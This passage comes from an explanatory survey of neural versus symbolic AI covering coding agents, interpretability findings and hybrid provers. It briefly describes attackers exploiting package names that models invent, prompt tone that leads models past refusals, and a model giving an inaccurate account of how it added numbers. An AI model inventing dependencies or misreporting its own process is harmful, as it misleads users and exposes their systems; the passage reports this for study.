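When a neural network writes programs, ordinary software can catch many of the things it makes up. A coding agent is a language model that can read files and run commands. Given a bug report, it searches the project for the relevant code, writes a change, and runs the compiler and the project's tests. If something fails, it reads the error message and tries again. The network writes symbolic expressions, and conventional programs interpret them exactly. Whether this makes the agent a hybrid depends on how the term is defined.

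In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues collected 2,294 real problems from the records of 12 open-source software projects and counted a problem as solved if the project's own tests passed. The best model they tested solved about 2%. By the end of 2025 the leading agents solved more than 80% of a checked subset of 500. Neural networks thus succeeded in a field where symbolic researchers had tried for decades to generate programs automatically, though the agents also depend on programming languages and compilers that people designed with explicit rules.

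Checks of this kind catch only some errors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of several of these projects review agent-written changes that had passed the tests. It reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half, for reasons such as poor code quality or damage to other parts of the program. An invented package name can also get past a check. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and found that almost a fifth of the software packages the code called for did not exist. Installing such a package normally fails, but models often repeat the same invented name, so an attacker could publish a harmful package under that name and the installer would accept it.

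### Which results people hear about

Deployment can show that a system is useful enough for someone to keep paying for it, and it exposes costs and errors that a laboratory test misses. It seldom shows how much the system contributed. In the 1980s an executive at the chemical company Du Pont said that its seventy expert systems in routine use had returned seven times their cost. Because that figure covers only systems in routine use, it leaves out any that staff had tried and abandoned. Sviokla (1989), in *A Field-Based Investigation into the Effect of Expert System Use*, noted that little research on expert systems had evaluated how they affected the performance of the organisations that used them.

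Reports of failure can be selective too. Senator cites a 2025 report from an MIT project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The project counted a pilot as a success only if it produced a measurable financial return, and many useful tools would fail that test in their first months.

In a controlled experiment in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, so a company relying on their estimates would have wrongly concluded that AI saved time.

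METR repeated the experiment with later tools and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first study now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. By then, between 30% and 50% of the participants said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on these tasks, so METR thought its result understated the benefit.

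## What researchers find inside trained networks

To test Newell and Simon's claim that general intelligence requires a symbol system, researchers need to know how a network reaches its answers. Test scores and years of profitable use don't show this, but researchers can record and change every number in a trained network, which nobody can do with a brain. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out from those numbers what a network computes.

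### Reading out and intervening

In a transformer, each token has a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that every layer updates. The simplest way to find out what a vector contains is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the vector, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vector contains information about that property.

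Being able to read information from a network's vectors does not show that the network uses it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a separate network to read vectors from seven language models. Given only the vector for the full stop after a sentence such as "The spy helped the poet", it reconstructed the sentence perfectly. But the language models themselves might never use the full stop's vector to retrieve the sentence.

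To test whether a network uses information encoded in its activity, researchers change that activity and watch the output. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), suppose researchers think part of the activity encodes which option is correct in a four-choice question. They copy that part from a run on a question whose answer is the third option into a run on a question whose answer is the first. If they are right, the model now picks the third option. This method is called patching. Ablation, which removes or disables a part, shows whether that part is necessary. By finding which parts change the answer and which earlier parts feed them, researchers can trace a circuit, the set of units that carries out a computation.

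### Heads that continue a pattern

The best-known circuit completes repeated sequences. Each transformer layer divides its attention among several heads, which work side by side. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, described how two heads in different layers cooperate. Suppose a text mentions "Tamsin Okoro" once, and later "Tamsin" appears again:

1. The head in the earlier layer has copied into each token a trace of the token before it, so the vector for "Okoro" also contains "after Tamsin".
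2. At the second "Tamsin", the head in the later layer looks for a token marked "after Tamsin". It finds "Okoro" and raises the probability that "Okoro" comes next.

The later head, called the induction head, generally completes "A B … A" with B, even for random tokens in an order that did not occur in the model's training data. This is a rule over variables, and Marcus had argued that networks with a separately trained connection for each item could not learn such rules.

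Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. In small models, removing the induction heads greatly reduced this ability. For large models the evidence was mostly correlational, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledged. Crosbie and Shutova supplied some of the missing evidence in 2025. They found that removing the strongest induction heads made models significantly worse at learning from examples in the prompt, according to *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026).

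### Addition on a circle

Networks can also learn algorithms that a programmer would be unlikely to write. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 50 + 80 gives 17. The network soon memorised the training data, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

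The network had learned to add as a clock does, where five hours after nine is two:

1. It places each number on a circle. The number a gets the angle 2π × 14a/113, so adding one moves the point 14/113 of the way round. The network stores the cosine and sine of this angle.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplication, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine.
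3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by the angle of c and scores the answer by the cosine of the angle that remains. The correct answer leaves no angle and scores 1.

An answer that is eight too high also scores 0.998 on this circle, because eight moves of 14/113 make 112/113 of a turn. The network therefore uses four more circles, on which each number moves the point by 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps out of 113. If the five circles are weighted equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the answer that is eight too high scores about 1.4.

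Ablations confirmed this account. Removing any one of the five circles greatly increased the network's error, and removing everything except the five reduced the error by 70%. The circuit had also grown gradually, well before accuracy suddenly rose.

Later studies found networks that average the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, and some researchers concluded that networks learn unrelated algorithms for the same task. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both algorithms are versions of one method, in which each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the right answer is the one in every set. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The circles also appear in quite different networks.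 *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a model that produces its answers as images.

Anyone who knows the rule "add and take the remainder" can predict almost everything this network does, but the network computes its answers with rotations and uses no digits or carrying. Rumelhart and McClelland's comparison with a planet, which moves in a regular orbit without applying a rule, fits this network better than their own model of verbs.

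### Does one unit stand for one concept?

Neuroscientists and neural network researchers have long disagreed about whether a single cell or unit can represent a single thing. Sceptics joked about a "grandmother cell" that would fire only for one's grandmother. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported a cell in a patient's brain that responded to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and in 2012 Google researchers found a unit that responded to cats' faces in a network trained on frames from YouTube videos. The distributed representations Hinton described in 1986 did not need such units, because each thing was represented by a pattern of activity across many units.

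The addition network falls between the two positions. No unit stands for the number 17, but 433 of the 512 hidden units each respond mainly to one of the five circles. In language models, most single units respond to several unrelated things. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic proposed an explanation in 2022 called superposition. A network can store more concepts than it has units if each concept is a pattern over many units and only a few concepts are active at a time, so they seldom interfere.

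Researchers try to undo this mixing with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a long list of patterns, called features, and rebuilds each of the first network's vectors from only a few of them. In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic split a layer of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the units. The next year Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and described itself as the bridge.

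These lists of features are less definitive than they look. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data but with different random starting weights, and in one case only about 30% of the features matched. Google DeepMind researchers also reported in 2025 that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse features did. Some concepts do not fit a list of separate patterns. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and that moving a point on the circle changes a model's answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

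Hinton was largely right that networks store information in distributed patterns, but such a pattern can still stand for one thing that people can name. A list of these patterns cannot fully represent a sentence, because it leaves out who does what to whom. Smolensky had designed his binding method to supply that information.

### Which attribute belongs to whom

A model that reads "Alice is friendly and Bob is tall" must keep track of which attribute belongs to which person. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that the model adds one extra pattern, a binding ID, to the vectors for both "Alice" and "friendly", and a different one to the vectors for "Bob" and "tall". To answer a question about Bob, it looks for the attribute with Bob's binding ID. A transformer can bind by addition, without Smolensky's multiplication, because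 it keeps a separate vector for each token.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this by changing the binding IDs. Random patterns did not work as IDs, but patterns between two valid ones often did, and models had trouble telling close IDs apart. In a symbolic program, by contrast, two labels are either the same or different.

Models also have more than one way to find the right item. Suppose a text says which foods are in which boxes, and the question is where the jam is. If jam was the second food listed, the model can look for the second box. Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied nine models on ten such tasks in *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) and found that this positional method works well at the beginning and end of a list but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models combine it with a search for the word "jam" and with a direct pointer to the answer.

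Training can also produce a more orderly method. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, gave a small transformer programs such as "a = 7, b = a, c = b" and asked for the value of one variable. The network had to follow chains of up to four steps and ignore irrelevant chains. At first it guessed numbers at random, then it favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally it learned to follow the chain.

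*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that every occurrence of a given variable lands in the same small region of a network's activity, whatever code surrounds it. This result comes from a probe, and the researchers had first picked out the 30 numbers in each vector that best identified the variable, so some clustering was to be expected. The clustering alone does not show that the network uses those numbers.

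### Stand-ins for A and B

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's infant experiments. A typical problem is "cup lamp cup, tree salt tree, moon door", and the answer is "moon". The words were random, and the model got 95% of the problems right.

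Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads, which work in sequence:

- In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the third word of each example with the two before it. They pass on the position of the matching word instead of the word itself, so "cup" and "tree" both receive a mark that amounts to "A".
- In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the marks in the finished examples to predict that an A comes next.
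- In later layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, which is "moon".

To check that the marks encode roles, they compared prompts such as "cup lamp cup" and "lamp cup cup". Both end in "cup", which is A in the first and B in the second. Copying the early heads' output from the second kind of prompt into the first pushed the model towards the B word. Removing heads from any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the correct answer to zero, while removing other heads from the same layers did so only when almost all were gone. The symbolic induction heads were almost entirely different from the ordinary induction heads.

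This comes close to designation in Newell and Simon's sense, since the mark for A lets the model retrieve whatever word A stands for. But the early and middle heads' output still contained traces of the particular words, so the marks are not purely abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why a model's reasoning can depend on what a problem is about.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks on the rules ABA and ABB. They then switched the role signal at the third word and counted how often the answer changed to the one the other rule gives. It changed 98% of the time if words could play either role during training, but almost never if each word had appeared only as an A or only as a B. The networks trained with fixed roles had learned which words go where, and they were nearly perfect on new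 problems of the same kind. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, networks with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, while networks with 10,000 words succeeded.

Training on more rules also helped. With 100 words, the answer switched 5% of the time after training on two rules and 95% of the time after training on ten. The network's design mattered much less. Even a network without attention switched its answer every time in all five runs.

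These experiments support part of each side's case. Fodor and Pylyshyn had said that nothing about a network requires it to represent structure, and here networks that scored equally well differed in whether they did so, depending on their training. But sufficiently varied examples reliably produced the structure without anyone building it in, which Marcus had not expected. The task was tiny, though, and Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three stages found in Llama. The test words also came from the training vocabulary, so the experiment does not test words absent from the training data.

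### Rules of thumb

Arithmetic is the clearest case of a symbolic task that language models have done in an unsymbolic way. In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several models did short sums. They found that the models relied on many units that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and not on a general procedure. Each unit favours the answers that fit its pattern, and together they usually favour the right one. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics".

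In 2025, Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated that the total was somewhere around 92, while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one, which matched what people write about addition but not what the network had done.

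In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported a more orderly method, in which three mid-sized language models place numbers on a helix and add them by rotation, much as Nanda's small network did. The accounts may overlap, since a unit that responds to numbers ending in 5 is also tuned to one of ten positions on a circle.

A second kind of evidence is that models' answers can change when the task does not. A cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places follows the same simple rule whatever the message. In 2023 McCoy, Griffiths and others reported that GPT-4 decoded such messages correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did much better overall but was still more accurate on likely sentences. Also in 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the layout of a prompt,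 such as its spacing and punctuation, could change a model's score by up to 76 percentage points. Griffiths and colleagues think that today's models are no longer extremely sensitive to wording, though a change of tone can still lead one to answer a dangerous request that it should refuse.

### Implementing, approximating or doing without symbols

McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, tested whether networks use the structure Smolensky had proposed in 1990, in which each word is bound to a role. They replaced vectors inside GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, with vectors calculated from his formula, and checked whether the model still gave the right answers on arithmetic, logic, computer code and three grammar tasks. With suitable roles, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. The method did much worse when all words had the same role, so its success depended on the choice of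 roles.

They could also edit one part of a sentence inside the network. After they moved "polite" from the role of describing the object to that of describing the subject, the model treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. The formula also predicted vectors for combinations of word and role that the researchers had left out when fitting it, which would not have worked if the network stored each combination as a separate pattern. Arithmetic was the exception, and replacing the vectors also reduced accuracy most on that task, which fits the evidence that models add by rules of thumb.

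Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that successful networks simply implement symbol systems, and Marcus took a similar position. Induction heads and the heads for A and B are the best evidence for this view, because the network follows a rule over variables and its answer changes when researchers change the variable. But networks can also mix up two binding IDs that are close together, and decode a cipher better when the message is a likely sentence, which an exact symbol system would not do. The prediction that networks would need structured representations has done better than the prediction that these representations would work exactly as classical symbols do.

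Rumelhart and McClelland expected symbols to be at most a useful description of what a network does. The arithmetic findings support this view, and so do Li and Webb's networks that learned which words go where. The patching experiments are harder to reconcile with it, because changing roles such as "A" and "subject" inside the network changed its answers as the description predicts. That should not happen if the roles were only a description.

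Smolensky argued in 1988 that networks only approximate symbol systems, and McCoy and colleagues think their results support this view. Their most striking evidence comes from the reader they trained to recover sentences from full stops. On complex sentences, it was right 71% of the time with GPT-OSS's own vectors and 96% with the cleaner vectors from Smolensky's formula. The reader seems to have learned a symbolic pattern that the model's own vectors match only roughly.

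Approximation fits the findings best, partly because it is the easiest of the three views to satisfy. Almost any imperfect match between a network and the researchers' description of it counts as support, even if the network is exact and the description is wrong. McCoy and colleagues also leave open what would make a network exact, whether more training, a larger size or greater numerical precision. The view would be easier to test if it predicted which mistakes a network will make, such as confusing neighbouring binding IDs.

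## Hybrid systems and tests of what each part adds

Even if the symbols inside a network are only approximate, an engineer can connect it to a program whose symbols are exact. Researchers have measured how much each part contributes in a few such hybrids, either by ablation or by building a competing system that lacks one of the parts.

### Rules in the weights and rules outside them

One of the best-known hybrids of the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik's KBANN, wrote rules into a network's weights. For the rule "if A and B, then C", it gave the connections from A and B to C's unit a weight of 4 each and subtracted 6 from the weighted sum of the inputs. When A and B are both on, the total is 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 and C has an activity of 0.88. When only one is on, the total is −2 and the activity is 0.12. Training on examples with backpropagation could then adjust the weights and so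 correct the rules.

In 1990 Towell, Shavlik and Michiel Noordewier tried the method on promoters, stretches of DNA that mark where a cell starts to copy a gene. Rules from the biological literature recognised none of the 53 promoters in a set of 106 sequences. A network that started from random weights misclassified eight of the 106, and one that started from the rules misclassified four. The test was small, but it suggests that rules that fail by themselves can still help a network that has only about a hundred examples to learn from.

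Many later hybrids keep the rules outside the network. In 2020 the computer scientist Henry Kautz sorted the possible arrangements into six types:

1. *Symbolic Neuro symbolic*: a network takes in symbols and produces symbols. Ordinary language models do this with tokens.
2. *Symbolic[Neuro]*: a symbolic program calls a network. AlphaGo's tree search used networks to suggest moves and judge positions.
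3. *Neuro | Symbolic*: a network turns raw data into symbols, and a symbolic program reasons about them. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner answers questions about pictures of blocks in this way.
4. *Neuro:Symbolic → Neuro*: a symbolic program generates training data for a network. In 2019 researchers at Facebook used computer algebra to generate formulas from which a transformer learned to integrate.
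5. *Neuro_Symbolic*: an engineer builds rules into the network's structure or its measure of error. Logic Tensor Networks raise the error when the network's answers break a rule.
6. *Neuro[Symbolic]*: symbolic reasoning takes place inside a network. Artur d'Avila Garcez and colleagues built networks that reason in temporal logic, and some writers also put a chatbot that calls a calculator here.

Not everyone accepts such a broad definition. *Neuro Symbolic Taxonomies* (2022), slides for an Arizona State University course on the field, follows Kautz's list but describes the type that includes ordinary language models as generally outside the course.

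### Adding two handwritten digits

It is easiest to see how a network and a rule can work together in a system that adds handwritten digits. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, joined a network that reads digits to a logic program with this rule:

if image X shows the digit m, and image Y shows the digit n, then X and Y add up to m + n

The network gives each image a probability for each digit, and the logic program treats these probabilities as uncertain facts. Suppose the network thinks the first image is a 2 with probability 0.9 and a 7 with probability 0.1, and the second is a 3 with probability 0.8 and an 8 with probability 0.2. There are four possible readings:

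| First digit | Second digit | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 10 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 10 |
| 7 | 8 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 15 |

The program adds the probabilities of readings that have the same sum, which gives a probability of 0.72 for 5, 0.26 for 10 and 0.02 for 15.

Manhaeve and colleagues labelled each training pair with its sum but not its digits. Suppose the images show a 2 and an 8, so the correct sum is 10. The program gave 10 a probability of 0.26, of which 0.18 came from the reading 2 + 8 and 0.08 from 7 + 3. Given that the sum is 10, the first reading therefore has a 69% chance of being right and the second 31%. Backpropagation pushes each of the network's outputs by the difference between its revised and original probabilities. For the second image, it pushes 8 up by 0.69 − 0.2 = 0.49 and 3 down by the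 same amount, a large correction in the right direction. For the first image, it pushes 2 down and 7 up by 0.21, a smaller step in the wrong direction. Other pairs correct this error, because images of a 2 occur with many different partners and only the reading "2" fits all the sums.

*Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), a longer paper on the system, compares it with a plain network that had to choose among the 19 possible sums directly:

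| Training pairs | Plain network | Network with the addition rule |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.5% | 97.2% |
| 3,000 | 78.3% | 92.2% |
| 300 | 23.6% | 67.2% |

The rule helped most when examples were scarce, although with 300 pairs the hybrid's accuracy varied greatly from run to run. The plain network had to learn all 100 combinations of two digits, while the hybrid's network had to recognise only ten digits. After training on single digits, the hybrid also added two-digit numbers correctly 93.4% of the time with no further training, compared with 60.9% for a plain network trained on 15,000 pairs of two-digit numbers.

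Manhaeve and colleagues got a similar result with sorting. They wrote a sorting program but left out the decision whether to swap two neighbouring numbers, which a network had to learn from sorted lists. After training on lists of two or three numbers, the program sorted lists of 64 without error. Networks had done badly on longer commands in the SCAN test, where they had to learn the whole procedure rather than one step of it.

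A logical rule can also mislead a network, because it can require the network's symbols to be consistent with one another but cannot determine what they refer to. In one variant, the sum was also given as an image, and without an extra restriction the network soon learned to call every digit 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. In another, two networks had to learn to read a pair of coins, given only whether the coins showed the same side. Of 100 runs, 11 ended with heads and tails labelled correctly, 33 with a different labelling that satisfied the rule equally well, and 56 with no solution. With 20 directly labelled examples, 96% of runs ended with the correct labelling.

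*DeepProofLog* (2025) describes a later system in the same tradition, whose tests still included adding handwritten digits, now with longer numbers. The task is useful for comparing hybrids with one another, but it can't show whether hard problems need hybrids, because a digit reader trained on labelled digits could pass its answers to a calculator.

### Geometry with a network and a deduction engine

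Mathematics is a harder test, and the checking is exact. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, presented AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils. It works in a loop:

1. A deduction engine applies geometric rules, and solves linear equations between angles, ratios and distances, until it reaches the conclusion or can find nothing new.
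2. If it has not reached the conclusion, a language model proposes a new point to add to the figure.
3. The engine runs again with the new point.

Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the problem is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine finds no proof using only the three given points. The language model then proposes adding D, the midpoint of BC. The three sides of triangle ABD equal those of triangle ACD, so the engine can now deduce that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine can check any step, but it can't add D itself, and there are infinitely many points to choose from.

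The engine also produced the network's training data. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random figures, had the engine deduce everything it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion, and these points became examples of helpful additions. This produced 100 million proofs, about nine million of which contained such points, and none came from a human solution. AlphaGeometry thus also fits Kautz's fourth type, in which a symbolic program produces the training data.

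Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 Olympiad problems from 2000 onwards that they could express in its language. They replaced the network with suggestions from GPT-4 and then with hand-written heuristics, such as adding particular points when two segments are equal and perpendicular. When they trained the network without first showing it proofs that consist only of deductions, the system solved 21 problems instead of 25. So a network that suggests points does better if it has learned what the engine can deduce from them.

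### Rivals without a network

Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues soon showed that the symbolic rivals in this test had been too weak. Their 2024 paper, *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, used an algebraic method that the mathematician Wu Wenjun published in 1978, which turns a figure into polynomial equations. For example, suppose a triangle has a right angle at C = (0, 0) and its other corners at A = (a, 0) and B = (0, b), and let M = (x, y) be the midpoint of AB. To prove that M is as far from A as from C, the assumption about x becomes the equation 2x − a = 0. The difference between the two squared distances is (x − a)² + y² − x² − y² = −a(2x − a). This is a multiple of 2x − a, so it is zero and the distances are equal.

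Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. Sinha and colleagues translated the problems for a different implementation of the method and solved 15, including two that AlphaGeometry had failed to solve. Fourteen of the 15 took under five seconds each on a laptop.

Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, kept AlphaGeometry's general plan but removed the neural network. They wrote a deduction engine about 20 times as fast and first added points at random. Their next program, HAGeo, prefers points with a special position. It computes the coordinates of an accurate drawing and proposes points such as a place where three lines happen to meet or a midpoint that happens to lie on a circle. Using a drawing to guide a proof is an old idea in symbolic AI. Herbert Gelernter's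 1959 geometry program at IBM used one to discard plainly false statements.

| System | Uses a network | Solved, of 30 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | yes | 0 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Deduction engine alone | no | 14 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with points from GPT-4 | yes | 15 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Engine with human heuristics | no | 18 | Trinh and colleagues |
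| AlphaGeometry | yes | 25 | Trinh and colleagues |
| Wu's method alone | no | 15 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Wu's method and the engine | no | 21 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Wu's method and AlphaGeometry | yes | 27 | Sinha and colleagues |
| Faster engine with random points | no | 25 | Duan and colleagues |
| HAGeo | no | 28 | Duan and colleagues |

Sinha and colleagues report that human gold medallists average 25.9 on these problems and silver medallists 22.9. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with only 24, because they found an error in one of its published proofs. A flaw in the engine, the part that was supposed to be exact, let the proof assume that three points lie on a line without proving it.

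Random points did as well as the network once the engine was fast enough to try thousands of them. The network had looked essential in the original ablation, where it added 11 problems to what the engine could solve alone, but the engine was slow then and the human heuristics were limited. An ablation measures what a part adds to the other parts as they are when it is tested.

Thirty problems are too few to rank systems whose scores differ by two or three problems. Duan and colleagues therefore collected 409 more, of which HAGeo solved 64%, random points 50% and AlphaGeometry 43%. They gave each method a roughly comparable amount of search on a single 64-core machine. AlphaGeometry's original test used a pool of 10,000 processors, so the comparison may understate what it can do. HAGeo also relies on people's knowledge of which points tend to be useful in plane geometry. Its success is good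 evidence that the old symbolic method of using expert knowledge to cut down search works in a subject small enough for experts to write that knowledge down.

Networks have improved as well. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) reports that the second version of AlphaGeometry solved 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, compared with 54% for the first. Some of these problems could not be expressed in the first version's language. *Euclid-Omni* (2026) describes a hybrid that solved 22 of the 30 problems after training on only 100,000 examples, about as many as AlphaGeometry solved after training on 20 million. Its network had already learned mathematics from text, which probably explains much of why it needed fewer examples.

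### Proofs that a computer checks

Geometry is unusual because an engine can find most of the steps in a proof. In algebra or number theory, researchers use a proof checker such as Lean. A mathematician writes a statement in Lean's language and then a series of commands called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. Lean checks that every step follows but does not choose the next tactic.

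In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (2025), Hubert, Mehta and colleagues trained a network to choose the tactics. Their system, AlphaProof, follows the design of the chess program AlphaZero. A transformer with three billion weights suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search uses both to decide which lines of proof to pursue. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so the system learns to prefer short proofs.

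A chess program can start every practice game from the same position, but a prover needs many different problems. Hubert and colleagues had a language model translate about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. Bad translations did no harm, because the system could still practise by trying to prove or disprove them. For each of the hardest problems, the system first generated millions of variants and practised on those.

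Hubert and colleagues measured what search and practice contributed on two sets of hard competition problems. Lengthening the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one AI chip raised the share of problems solved by more than ten percentage points. Practice on variants of the problems added another 15 points. They could not test Lean's contribution by removing it, because it supplied every reward the network learned from.

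At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the contest. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems, which is silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean, and the computation took days, while contestants have nine hours.

A year later, systems that wrote in ordinary language overtook it. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's Olympiad within the contestants' time limit, a gold-medal score. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, with no proof checker. This is the closest thing to a test of what Lean adds, but the comparison is rough because the systems also differed by a year of general progress and a great deal of computing power. Formal provers improved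 too. The company Harmonic reported that its system Aristotle had solved five of the same six problems with proofs in Lean.

The two methods needed human labour at different points. Someone has to check a proof in English line by line, as experienced markers did in 2025. Lean checks formal proofs automatically, but people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

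### New theorems

Olympiad problems have known answers, and by 2026 they were no longer hard for the best systems. In July, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's contest (AFP, July 2026, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*).

General models have also begun to settle open questions, and people confirm the answers in different ways. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a set on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (The Decoder, May 2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion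 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (July 2026) noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

Longer arguments are harder to check by hand, so Lean has become important for them. Andreas Maier reported in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) that OpenAI had released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer, with the exponent formalised in Lean. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean, according to *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December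 2026).

Lean can also find errors that people have missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The work exposed mistakes, most of them minor, in the human proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

In these cases the network proposed proofs and the symbolic program checked them. People wrote Lean's rules for judging a proof, but the network learned from examples how to search for one, a task that a symbolic programmer of the 1970s would have expected to need explicit rules. Lean also helps with the search, because a model can try a step, read Lean's error message and try again. Neither the Olympiad scores nor the new theorems show how much this feedback contributes, since nobody has published the same model's results on the same open problems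 with and without it.

### A program with no network

In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger built AlexNot, a purely symbolic program, to see how far AI could go without deep learning. They tested it on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

AlexNot searches for a short program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. It scores each candidate by its length and its remaining errors, so a brief instruction such as "turn every shape upside down" scores better than a long list of individual squares. It then makes random changes to the better candidates and scores the results. Hand-written pattern detectors suggest promising changes. A person can read the winning program and see its rule.

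AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of the 2025 contest, though those came from a different, hidden set of puzzles. They put AlexNot's cost at less than a five-thousandth of those entries' cost. They then combined it with NVARC, the neural program that had won the contest with about 24%, and the pair scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard. The symbolic program therefore probably solves some puzzles that the network misses, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the two scores may not come from the same hidden puzzles.

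This is far below the 84.6% that Gemini 3 Deep Think reached in February 2026 with much more computing power. But AlexNot shows that program search can still solve some of the puzzles with very little computation, and the gain from using it alongside NVARC suggests that the two methods fail on different puzzles. Case and Danger say they do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. They wrote AlexNot with help from Claude, which is a neural network, although the program itself does not use one.

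### What counts as a hybrid

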